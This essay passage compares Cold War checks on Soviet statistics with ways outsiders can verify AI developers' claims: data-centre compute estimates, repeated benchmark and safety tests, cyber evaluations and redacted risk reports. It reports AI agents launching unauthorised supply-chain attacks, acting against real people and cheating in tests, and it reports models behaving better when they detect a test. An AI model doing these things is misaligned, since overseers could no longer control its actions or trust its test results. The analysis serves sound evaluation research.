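| Moorsteen and Powell | 1937 costs | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.7 |

The official figure for 1955 falls from 20.7 to 17 times the 1928 level once the 1928 base includes the small workshops that the statisticians had left out. Harrison compares this with independent estimates of 5.6 to 6.7, the lowest of which is the Fisher version of Nutter's civilian index. Over 27 years, a 17-fold rise means growth of about 11 percent a year, and the independent range means 6.6 to 7.3 percent. These independent estimates are less than half the official multiple but still imply very fast growth. Not all independent estimates fall in this range, however, and Francis Seton's 12-fold figure is well above it.

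Abram Bergson of Harvard measured national income, which includes farming and services as well as industry. He valued output at factor cost, which is the cost of the labour and other resources used to produce it, without taxes and subsidies. Official figures showed national income rising 3.86-fold from 1928 to 1937. Bergson found a 2.75-fold rise at 1928 costs but only a 1.62-fold rise at 1937 costs, a difference due solely to the choice of year. Dikhanov, a World Bank economist, argues that such choices can affect an international comparison considerably more than suspected misreporting does.

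### The CIA and Khanin on 1950 to 1987

The CIA took over Bergson's approach and carried it forward to the end of the Soviet Union. Grigorii Khanin, the Soviet economist who had attacked the official growth rates in print in 1987, made his own estimates. Both appear in Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, with the following average growth rates of national income in percent a year:

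| Period | Official | Khanin | CIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 1985–87 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

According to the chapter's text, national income in 1987 was 10.8 times its 1950 level in the official figures and 5.8 times in the CIA's. The official growth rates in the table compound to 10.7, close to the text's figure, but the CIA rates compound to only 3.9. Population growth cannot explain the difference, because the table's rates are for the whole economy. The chapter's separate figures for output per head grow about one percentage point a year more slowly (roughly 2 percent in 1970–75, for example, against 3.0 percent in the table). The 5.8 is probably an error, and the CIA's estimate was closer to a fourfold rise.

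The growth rates estimated by Khanin, a fierce domestic critic, compound to a 4.0-fold increase in national income. This almost exactly matches the CIA's estimate of total growth, although Khanin used the Soviet definition of national income, which leaves out many services. But Khanin's estimates show faster growth than the CIA's in the 1950s and almost no growth by the early 1980s.

Their agreement does not extend to the earlier decades. Khanin estimated that national income in 1950 was 1.7 times its 1928 level, while Bergson's estimates were 2.3 to 2.4 times and the official figure was 8.4 times. For industry alone, though, Khanin's estimate for 1940 was about 3.5 times the 1928 level, slightly above the estimates by Nutter and by Moorsteen and Powell.

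### Why the tonnages had to be roughly true

Changing the weights in an index cannot correct a false tonnage. In the example of steel and cloth, if steelworks overstate their final-year output by 10 percent, the index rises from 2.1 to 2.22. If they overstate both years by 10 percent, steel output still appears to triple and the index stays at 2.1. Exaggeration by a constant percentage therefore distorts comparisons of size but not growth rates, while exaggeration that increases over time distorts both.

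Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) relied on this distinction in *The Data*. They believed that Soviet industries generally overstated their output, especially low-priority industries and those whose products were hard to measure, but they could not say by how much. They doubted that the overstatement had kept growing after the first years of planning. Growth measured from 1928 would therefore be somewhat too high, while growth measured from a later year might be too high, too low or about right.

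They also complained that the government released output figures selectively. Leaving out failures made industry look better, but leaving out fast-growing military production made it look worse, and nobody could tell which effect was larger. Their other complaint was that labels could mislead. For example, the "silk fabrics" in Soviet tables were mostly rayon.

Even so, Nutter and colleagues thought the data were usable with care. People at each level of the hierarchy pressed those below them for the truth while trying to mislead those above. In their view, the pressure to misreport was stronger, but the pressure for accuracy limited it. The figures also made economic sense when put together. They showed growth in individual industries slowing as the industries matured, as it does elsewhere, and they reflected changes in industry that foreigners could see for themselves.

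Consistency of this kind is useful but limited evidence. In the United States, trade associations, private researchers and rival politicians all had reasons to challenge a government figure. The Soviet government published every series, so an economist who compared steel with coal was testing one official figure against another. A better reason to believe the tonnages is that factories would have noticed missing deliveries.

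### Where the economists' own estimates went wrong

Simply counting machines misses improvements in their quality. When Soviet factories replaced the Fordson-Putilovets tractor with the International, which was twice as heavy and powerful, a simple count would have treated the two as equal, but Moorsteen counted one International as two Fordsons. In about two-thirds of cases he could match a new machine with a close or exact equivalent, and in the rest he compared features such as weight and power. Hodgman and Nutter used fewer and broader categories, so they missed much of this improvement. Harrison concludes that this made their machinery indexes too low.

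Moorsteen's study estimated that machinery output rose thirteenfold between 1928 and 1937, compared with the official tenfold. That estimate is a Fisher index. The rise was 18-fold at 1928 prices but 8.9-fold at 1937 prices, slightly below the official figure. It is therefore safer to conclude that the official machinery index for these years was not badly inflated than that it was too low.

Khanin objected that Moorsteen overstated the fall in machinery prices by including vehicles that were still moving from costly early production to mass production. Khanin would have relied on products that factories already made in quantity and whose prices rose, such as railway locomotives. Harrison replies that a new product gets cheaper as it succeeds, so leaving these products out would hide real growth. Tractors and motor vehicles were too important to ignore. Their prices more than halved, and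 their share of machinery output rose from 1 percent to 37 percent in nine years.

Many readers nevertheless preferred the lower estimates. The economists Peter Wiles and Alec Nove distrusted the elaborate studies of the 1960s, which generally found faster growth than the simpler ones of the 1950s, and Khanin later credited the simpler studies with better economic intuition. Harrison describes a competition for credibility in which estimates could only move down. Everyone knew that the official figures were too high, so a low figure seemed honest. But a researcher can also get a low figure by using too few products, so the quality of a study can't be judged by how low its estimate is.

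The CIA made mistakes in both directions, and Noren describes several of them in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. In 1977 the agency forecast that Soviet oil production would peak at 550 to 600 million tons a year by the early 1980s at the latest, then drop sharply. Production reached 616 million tons in 1983, dipped in 1985 and climbed to 624 million in 1987. The agency had underestimated both Soviet oil reserves and the government's willingness to move resources to Siberia. Although oil is among the easiest products to count, the forecast depended on judgements about geology and politics that past production figures could not provide.

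A year earlier, the CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from less than 8 percent of the economy to between 11 and 13 percent. About 90 percent of the increase came from revising what weapons cost in rubles, and almost none came from finding more tanks or missiles. The analysts had counted the weapons fairly well but misjudged the burden on the economy because they had the wrong prices.

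### How large was the Soviet economy?

The CIA's critics cared most about the size of the Soviet economy compared with the American one. Growth rates require prices from only one country, but a comparison of size requires prices that fit two countries with very different goods, and the result depends on whose prices the analyst uses. In 1955 Soviet gross national product (GNP), the usual measure of total output, was 53 percent of the American figure at dollar prices but only 27 percent at ruble prices. Each economy looks larger at the other country's prices because it makes more of the goods that it can produce cheaply. The CIA usually quoted the geometric mean of the two figures, which was 38 percent.

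To find out how many dollars a ruble was worth, analysts consulted American companies and bought Soviet products for American manufacturers to appraise. They still could not fully allow for poor quality, narrow choice and empty shops, and they warned that their comparisons were an upper limit. In the 1980s one CIA estimate put Soviet output per head at 57 percent of the American level, slightly above the Soviet statistical office's own 55 percent. Other estimates from that decade were as low as 12 percent.

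In 1990 and 1991 Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan accused the CIA of having misinformed presidents for decades, saying the Soviet economy had turned out to be about a third of the size the agency believed. Trachtenberg (2018), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War*, traces how newspapers and some scholars came to repeat this as fact, and finds the evidence for it weak. The CIA put Soviet GNP in 1975 at 58 percent of the American level. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated about 45 percent, so the CIA's figure was probably too high by roughly a quarter or a third. If Moynihan had been right, the true figure would have been about 19 percent, and it is hard to see how an economy that small could have supported the Soviet armed forces.

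Moynihan also said that the agency kept reporting a soaring Soviet economy. In the late 1950s it did expect rapid growth, and its director warned Congress that the gap with the United States could narrow dangerously by 1970. But in January 1964 it announced that Soviet growth had fallen below 2.5 percent in the two previous years. Trachtenberg shows that by 1966 specialists treated the slowdown as common knowledge.

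The House intelligence committee asked a group of outside economists to review the CIA's record. Their November 1991 report, quoted in MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*, called most of the agency's reports on Soviet growth up to 1988 "accurate, illuminating, and timely". The reviewers found it hard to believe that anyone who had read the agency's annual public reports could think they described a booming economy. They were much more critical of its comparisons of economic size, because they thought publishing a single average of the dollar and ruble figures invited misunderstanding, particularly when the two were more than 25 percentage points apart.

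The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reached a similar view about how the CIA should present its estimates. GAO (1990) told Congress that economists widely used the CIA's figures as an alternative to the official ones, but it listed problems with the underlying statistics, with changes in quality and with unreported economic activity. The GAO's *Soviet Economy* (1991) recommended that the CIA publish a range of estimates, explain how it calculated the range and collect new Soviet prices. The GAO later closed all its recommendations without action because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

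MacEachin had run the CIA's Soviet analysis office for much of the 1980s, so he was defending his own record. He accepted that the agency had "almost certainly" failed to allow fully for differences in quality, but argued that a lower ratio would not have changed its message that the economy was in serious trouble. Noren, another defender, thought realistic corrections might reduce a ratio of 50 percent to 40 percent, but no lower. Charles Wolf of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, put the true figure at no more than 30 percent and thought the CIA had also overstated growth by at least a couple of percentage points a year. Maddison (1998), in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy*, thought the criticism too harsh and the work on growth rates particularly good.

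The CIA also tested its comparisons with a statistical model that predicted a country's GNP from physical indicators. The model put Soviet GNP per head in 1980 at $5,360, about 4 percent below the $5,600 from the CIA's usual method. The small gap suggests that the ruble-dollar conversions were not wildly wrong. But the agreement is weaker support than it first appears, because both methods drew on Soviet official data and relied on counts of physical goods, which don't capture quality well.

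### Night lights as a check on reported growth

Satellites can now provide physical data that no national statistics office controls. In the 2022 paper *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, the economist Luis Martínez compared countries' night-time light with their reported growth in gross domestic product (GDP), a measure similar to GNP. Richer places generally use more light, so light and reported GDP should rise together.

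Light is a rough guide to output in any one country, because growth in mining and growth in software do not add the same amount of light. Martínez therefore compared groups of countries. If all governments reported honestly, a given increase in light should on average go with about the same increase in reported GDP in democracies and autocracies. Martínez found that it went with a larger increase in the less free countries. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by roughly 35 percent, so that a true rate of 4 percent would be reported as about 5.4 percent.

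The method avoids the main weakness of the Soviet studies because the light data do not come from government ministries. However, the same growth may produce different amounts of light in autocracies and democracies, and Martínez had to test and rule out such explanations. The result is also an average, so it gives a reason to doubt autocracies' growth figures in general but does not show that a particular government inflated its figures in a particular year.

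### What outsiders can count at an AI developer

AI development leaves large physical traces. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. Satellites can photograph the buildings. Power companies and local authorities hold records of grid connections, generators and permits, and chip makers report their sales to investors.

The research group Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements to estimate the power capacity of large AI data centres. Cooling equipment is especially informative because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so the size and number of the fans and chillers outside the building limit how much power the chips inside can use. Analysts can use the power estimate to work out roughly how many chips there are and how much computing they can do.

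Suppose a site has enough cooling for 300 megawatts, and each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. The site can then run about 200,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training achieves 40 percent of that speed, together they perform 8 × 10^19 operations a second. They would pass 10^26 operations, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply, in about two weeks. If the estimate were too high or too low by a factor of two, it would take them about one month or one week. An outsider can therefore be fairly sure that the owner of such a site can train a model covered by the law.

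Whether it has done so is harder to establish. The same chips could be in use for answering customers' questions or training several smaller models, and the building would look the same from above. Chips also raise Moorsteen's tractor problem. A new chip may do several times the work of an old one, so analysts have to measure computing capacity, not just count chips. Engineers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, so the physical scale of a project is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model can do.

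Images alone can sometimes test a simpler claim. The AI company xAI used gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that opposed the turbines, published aerial photographs showing 35 of them, although xAI had applied for a permit for 15. The city's mayor said that only 15 were running. The group then released thermal images showing 33 turbines giving off heat.

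The images contradicted a claim by the mayor about air pollution, not a claim about how an AI model behaves. They showed only which turbines were hot when the aircraft passed, not how much the turbines emitted. But the group did not need the company's data or permission, and the group's opposition to the site could not change how many turbines were hot. Anyone who doubted the count could check it against the images.

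Checks like these suit claims about the size of a data centre, whether a developer has enough hardware to cross a computing threshold, and a site's effects on local air and power supplies. Developers may have reasons to misstate these facts in either direction. A company raising money could exaggerate the size of its sites, while one seeking a permit could play down its generators.

Physical evidence of this kind can't verify the main claims in a system card, because safety has no natural unit. Economists who distrusted the price of Soviet steel could use the tonnage instead. If a developer releases a model's individual answers, readers who distrust its safety score can examine them, but somebody still has to decide which questions to ask and which answers count as dangerous. Two models trained on the same chips with the same amount of electricity can differ completely in whether they will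 help someone build a weapon. Satellites also can't check a company's promise to devote a fifth of its computing to safety research, because a chip running a safety test draws power and gives off heat like any other.

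## Evidence from repeating the measurement

Although safety has no natural unit, an outsider can often repeat a developer's safety test, or run a similar one, and compare the results. Western experts checked Soviet figures in much the same way. Engineers went into factories and compared the production records with the equipment, while analysts who could not inspect the farms estimated the harvest themselves.

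### American engineers in Soviet steelworks

Under an exchange agreement of January 27, 1958, American specialists visited Soviet iron and steel, electronics, plastics, electric power and antibiotics plants that year and the next. British experts made similar trips. Allen says the visitors could check production records against the plants' capacity in some cases, but not all.

The Americans did this extensively in steel, where they visited plants with 40 percent of Soviet capacity. Nobody reported a case of falsification, although they remained sceptical of some figures they received.

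A visiting engineer can estimate the most steel a plant could make in a year from the number and size of its furnaces and the time each batch takes. If that limit is 1 million tons and the plant reports 1.2 million, the report is wrong. But if the plant made 900,000 tons and reports 950,000, the engineer will probably not notice. The visits were good evidence that steel output figures were not being invented on a large scale, but they could not rule out the small, temporary "borrowing" of output that Allen thought common.

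Steel was also a favourable case because the government gave it high priority and it is easy to weigh, unlike the goods whose figures Nutter and his colleagues trusted least.

The hosts knew the Americans were coming. A director could clean up the workshops, put the best workers on the shift and steer the guests away from a broken furnace, but could not add half a million tons of furnace capacity before the visit. Preparation could easily mislead visitors about working conditions or the quality of the steel, but less easily about the plant's capacity.

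### Harvest estimates from soil, weather and satellites

American farm delegations brought back little or no evidence that could be used to check the published crop figures. Experts considered these figures less reliable than the industrial ones. Many of the people collecting them had little training, and peasants had long experience of deceiving tax collectors. In 1951 the government decreed that a collective farm could not report that an animal had died of natural causes unless a veterinarian confirmed it.

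The Soviet and American governments both used the weather to check reported Soviet harvests. Analysts worked out how weather and yield had been related in past years, then used the current year's rain and temperatures to estimate its yield. A Soviet inspection office checked local reports this way, and American intelligence officers later used the same method to check the official totals. The CIA made its first attempt in 1952.

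The method can expose a claim that does not fit the weather, such as a record crop in a drought. It is much worse at detecting a constant exaggeration. If officials overstated every year's yield by 10 percent, an analyst who relied on past yields would also estimate about 10 percent too high, and the estimate would match the official figure.

In 1957 the CIA used a different comparison to assess the New Lands programme, Khrushchev's campaign to plough up grassland. In less than two years, Soviet farmers had begun cultivating an area 25 percent larger than all the wheat land in the United States, and the first yields were high. The CIA's analysts compared the soil and growing conditions with those of Canada's spring wheat belt and looked at 16 years of yields from similar Soviet regions. According to Noren, they concluded that yields would average little more than half of what official statements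 implied.

The analysts' forecast did not show that officials had falsified a harvest, and the early crops may have been as good as the government said. Weighing the grain in one of those years could have confirmed the official figure, but it would not have shown what the land would yield in an ordinary year. The analysts did better by examining how similar land had performed over many years.

By the 1970s the CIA had a well-funded programme that combined weather data, agricultural expertise and satellite images to follow the Soviet grain crop through the season. Its reports were in strong demand because the Soviet Union had begun to buy grain abroad after poor harvests. Noren judges that the programme's models tracked actual yields fairly well, but that their range of error was too wide to estimate Soviet grain imports reliably in most years.

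A modest error in estimating the harvest produces a proportionally larger error in estimating imports. Suppose the country needs 210 million tons of grain and the model predicts a harvest of 180 million, give or take 15 million. That error is about 8 percent of the harvest but half of the predicted shortfall of 30 million tons, which could be anywhere from 15 to 45 million. The reports were most useful for warning of big changes in the crop, which could send Soviet buyers into the world market.

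No outsider weighed the whole Soviet crop, so the "actual" yields in such a comparison came largely from Soviet records. Agreement between those records and an outside model is still informative, because harvests rose and fell sharply with the weather, and officials who invented good harvests would have had trouble matching the model's bad years.

In 1985 a few CIA analysts suggested that a better climate since the 1960s, rather than better farming, accounted for most of the increase in Soviet grain yields. An official could therefore have reported the yields correctly but wrongly credited the increase to agricultural policy, much as an AI developer can credit its safety work with a gain that came from a bigger model.

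### Two AI scores that outsiders could not reproduce

An AI model is easier to re-test than a harvest because outsiders can give it the same questions, but few do. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2 percent of nearly 50,000 pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. They also compared 181 groups of results in which more than one organisation had measured the same thing, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the researchers' threshold of 5 percent. That threshold does not account for chance variation, and a difference alone does not show which score was more accurate.

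One of the best-known disagreements concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it said that o3 could solve more than 25 percent of them and that no other model could solve more than about 2 percent. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, later tested the model itself and published the results on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored around 10 percent (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

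Chance probably doesn't explain a gap of 15 points. If each side had used 300 problems of similar difficulty, chance alone would rarely have produced a gap of more than about 6 points. A better explanation is that OpenAI used more computing to get its score. In the company's announcement, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that o3 passed 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model do a lot of computing on each problem. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes the 25 percent as a likely upper bound, from a version that used more computing than the one OpenAI released.

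So both figures can be correct. OpenAI had disclosed the most important condition, but customers who remembered only the 25 percent figure would have expected too much of the product they could buy.

Epoch AI was not wholly independent of OpenAI. It acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 of the problems, and that Epoch AI had not explained this relationship clearly enough. The funding gave Epoch AI a reason to be lenient, but it still published a much lower result than OpenAI's.

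In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on which of two anonymous answers people prefer, but it was not the version Meta had released. LMArena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. According to The Decoder (2025), the customised model's answers were consistently longer, had more formatting and often included emoticons.

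LMArena then tested the released version of Meta's Maverick model, which ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

Real people had preferred the answers behind the original ranking, so Meta had not invented it. The leaderboard did not forbid customised models, and Meta had included the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that readers were not told that the result did not apply to the model they could download. LMArena changed its policies afterwards. Outsiders could find the problem because Meta had released Maverick's weights. If the developer had kept the model private, they would have had no second version to test.

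### Repeating safety results

Most of FrontierMath's problems have a definite answer, so the two sides could at least agree on what counted as correct. There is no such agreement on what makes an answer harmful. Researchers usually have another AI model, known as a judge, decide using written scoring rules.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the choice of judge affects a benchmark's results. They collected 13 models' answers to the questions in five safety benchmarks, then had each benchmark's judge score all the answers. On one benchmark's questions, its own judge rated 97 percent of the answers unsafe. The other four judges rated about 45, 35, 29 and 12 percent of the same answers unsafe.

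The strictest judge counted almost any answer to a forbidden question as unsafe, while the most lenient required specific harmful details. For eight of the 13 models, changing the judge altered the unsafe rate more than changing the questions did, a result Khan and Hadfield-Menell call only suggestive.

The choice of benchmark affected rankings least for models that were clearly safe or clearly unsafe. Models in the middle changed rank more, and one adapted for finance shifted by nine places out of 13. The similarity of the rankings also depended on the type of harm, with an average correlation between benchmarks of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. An outsider whose privacy ranking differs from the developer's has therefore learned little about the developer's honesty.

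Refusals are easier to measure consistently than unsafe help. In pilot data from *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges agreed on whether the model had refused in 97.9 percent of 2,376 answers from a Gemini model and 99.3 percent of 1,794 from a DeepSeek model. But replacing one judge with the other raised the share of answers labelled as giving unsafe help from 6.4 to 17.4 percent.

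A model's refusal rate can be accurate but not apply to products that other companies build with the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on explicitly harmful requests, both alone and inside two software packages that turn a model into a chemistry assistant. In one adversarial test, the model refused 80 percent of the requests on its own, but only 6 and 8 percent inside the two packages. The share of requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 2 percent to 60 percent in both packages. This was a single evaluation of 50 requests, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. A refusal rate is also not enough by itself, because many of the answers that were not refusals were not successful harmful answers either.

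Competitors can repeat each other's safety tests. In 2025 Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than expected. Anthropic's researchers had given the models instructions that encouraged them to comply, so the result does not show how often ordinary users would get such help. A rival has the skill to run a demanding test and an interest in finding faults. Each company also knew the other was testing its models, which gave both a reason to be fair.

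In September 2026, an outside test seemed to contradict OpenAI's safety results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had said that, overall, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then found that, in simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission more often than previous OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other programs depend on. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts independent findings that the model overstepped its limits with OpenAI's praise for how well it respected "task boundaries".

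Both findings can be true, because an overall rate can fall while one kind of violation becomes more common. But AISI's result gave readers a warning they could not have got from OpenAI's overall claim alone.

### Telling an honest difference from a distorted one

When two results disagree, an investigator can change one test's conditions step by step until they match the other's. In an invented example, a developer reports that its model gives harmful answers to 4 percent of dangerous requests, and an outsider gets 19 percent.

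| Test | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Outsider's original test | 19% |
| With the developer's version of the model | 17% |
| With the product's safeguards also switched on | 8% |
| With the developer's scoring rules as well | 5% |
| Developer's published result | 4% |

With 500 requests, chance can easily move a rate of 5 percent by about 2 points in either direction, so it could explain the remaining gap. Most of the original difference arose because the developer had tested the product that customers use, which includes safeguards, while the outsider had tested the model without them. Both results are useful, since a thief who stole the model's weights could run it without the safeguards.

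If the outsider still got 15 percent after matching everything, the published figure would be in serious doubt. The discrepancy might come from a mistake rather than deception, but the developer would have to explain it.

A complete match doesn't mean that the developer described its result fairly. Meta's leaderboard score may have been repeatable with the experimental model. Readers also need to know whether the developer disclosed the test conditions and whether those conditions resemble how people will use the model.

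The number of attempts and the amount of computing matter especially in tests of dangerous abilities. AISI reports that raising the usual limits on computing changes how capable AI agents appear, how difficult a task they can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. An outsider with a small budget may therefore get a lower, more reassuring score than the developer. A repeat that uses fewer attempts or less computing should not count as a correction of the developer's result.

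Repeating many tests can reveal a pattern that a single comparison would miss. Epoch AI has compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, with the results of its own standardised runs. If honest differences were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least nine out of ten favouring the developer would be about 1 percent. But some honest differences do favour developers, who know their own models well and can often get higher ability scores from them. Developers also get lower harmful-answer rates when they test with every safeguard switched on. A one-sided pattern is therefore a reason to match the test conditions more carefully before accusing anyone of distortion.

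Investigators can repeat a measurement only if they know the original conditions, and developers usually leave even the basic settings out of their published results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that anyone who reports a safety score also state the judge model and its version, the scoring instructions, the threshold for calling an answer unsafe, and how the result changes under other reasonable choices.

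### The UK's test of OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Outside tests can also support a developer's account. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. It was the first model OpenAI had given this rating.

OpenAI had explained in August that a model can reach that level in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a complete, novel attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

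The security company Irregular tested Astra that month on real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. But neither model solved any challenges at the highest level, "Elite". A reader with only these results might have wondered whether OpenAI had rated the model too high.

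AISI tested whether models could carry out a complete attack. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reported that both models had broken into the network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

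GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so a mediocre model is very unlikely to have done so by luck.

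AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. AISI's results are compatible with Irregular's, because breaking into a simulated company network is a different task from finding new flaws in the best-protected real products. AISI's test was also easier than a real attack in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

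OpenAI's cooperation made the test possible. AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the cyber safeguards were off. The results therefore confirm OpenAI's claims about the models' abilities, but the test did not cover its claims about the safeguards that protect the public.

Outside testing can also stop when it is most needed. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around October 1. OpenAI had announced the "Critical" rating a month before most testing resumed.

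### When a model recognises a test

A Soviet director could prepare a factory for visitors because he knew when they were coming. An AI model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would with ordinary users. The developer and an outsider could therefore both run the test honestly and get the same misleadingly reassuring result.

AI agents can work out a good deal about their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite precautions, an agent it had run in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

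Researchers know less about how much such recognition changes behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. The researchers deleted that remark and let the model continue. When the remark had been about a test of the model's abilities, the model refused 54.0 percent of the time if it mentioned the test again and 32.9 percent of the time if it did not. When the remark had been about a safety test, the figures were 76.3 and 67.2 percent.

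These gaps do not show that recognising a test causes a model to refuse, because an obviously dangerous request may both look like a test and give the model good reason to refuse. When the researchers compared answers with and without the original remark, keeping it raised refusals by less than 1 point in the ability cases and about 4 points in the safety cases. They do not present even that comparison as a finding.

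Developers also have trouble measuring how often models recognize tests. In a revision to its system card, OpenAI (2026) says that it counts a model's reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it only when the model writes that reasoning down. If a new model has a lower count than the previous one, it may be thinking less about tests, or it may just be writing less about them.

Test recognition weakens some results more than others. The American engineers could trust the size of a furnace more than the tidiness of a workshop, because a director could not fake the furnace for a day. Similarly, a model that breaks into Zero Energy 12 times out of 12 can do so whether or not it knew that the network was a simulation. Testers must still check how it succeeded, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence, like the tidy workshop.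 A model that recognises the test can refuse every harmful request and still answer some of them later, and a second test would not reveal this if the model recognised that one too.

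## Evidence from documents not written for publication

The Soviet state used its own statistics to run its economy, so if it had published false totals, it would have needed true ones for its planners. Anyone who obtained the true totals could have exposed the difference. Allen asked whether the statistical office kept two sets of books, one for running the economy and the other "to throw dust in Western eyes".

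### The captured plan for 1941

The best evidence is a 750-page classified document, marked "Not for Publication", that set out the state economic plan for 1941. The German army captured it during the invasion of the Soviet Union, and American intelligence officers recovered it at the end of the war. Analysts compared it with published statistics, particularly those announced at the Communist Party congress of 1939. According to Allen, the figures were identical except for minor discrepancies that the analysts could explain.

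The plan was unusually good evidence because it was written for officials who had to share out coal and steel, and no Soviet official had chosen to show it to foreigners. The American engineers who later toured Soviet steelworks, by contrast, saw what their hosts had agreed to show them.

The comparison tested only the last step in the reporting chain, from the planners to the public. Suppose steelworks make 100 tons and report 105. If the planners work with 105 and the government publishes 120, a captured document will reveal the extra 15 tons. If the government also publishes 105, the two documents will match and the other 5 tons will stay hidden. The captured plan was therefore strong evidence against a separate set of false totals for publication, but not against false reporting by factories.

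Comparing internal documents with published figures also could not expose hidden inflation, because planners used the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" in their own work, so both sets of figures contained the same error.

A match also can't show that the government published everything important. The size of the secret plan suggests how much it kept back.

The plan was also a single document from Stalin's time. Allen used it to help judge statistics published under Khrushchev almost twenty years later, and the government could have changed its methods by then. His case for the later figures depended more on the planners' continuing need for accurate reports.

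After 1991, historians could read many of the planners' files. The files confirmed that officials had no secret, more accurate index of industrial output. Harrison's work shows that they themselves relied on the faulty 1926/27 prices. The archives also hold records of Party investigations into plan fraud, a kind of false reporting that the comparison with the 1941 plan could not have detected.

The historian R. W. Davies found an important exception in the archives. In the early 1930s the government published defence budgets far below its actual spending, so for military spending, at least, it did keep two sets of books. A false defence budget was easier to maintain than a false steel total, because it could mislead foreign governments without disrupting deliveries to factories. The agreement between secret and published figures in 1941 is therefore good evidence about the subjects that analysts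 compared, but weaker evidence about subjects on which the state had more reason to lie.

### Anthropic's private and public risk reports

Some AI developers openly keep two versions of a safety report. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes a full risk report for internal use and publishes a redacted one. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outside evaluators see more than the public can.

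METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has the longest published record of reviewing these reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so reviewers could compare the two, much as analysts had compared the captured plan with Soviet publications. But Anthropic chose what to hand over, and METR warned at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

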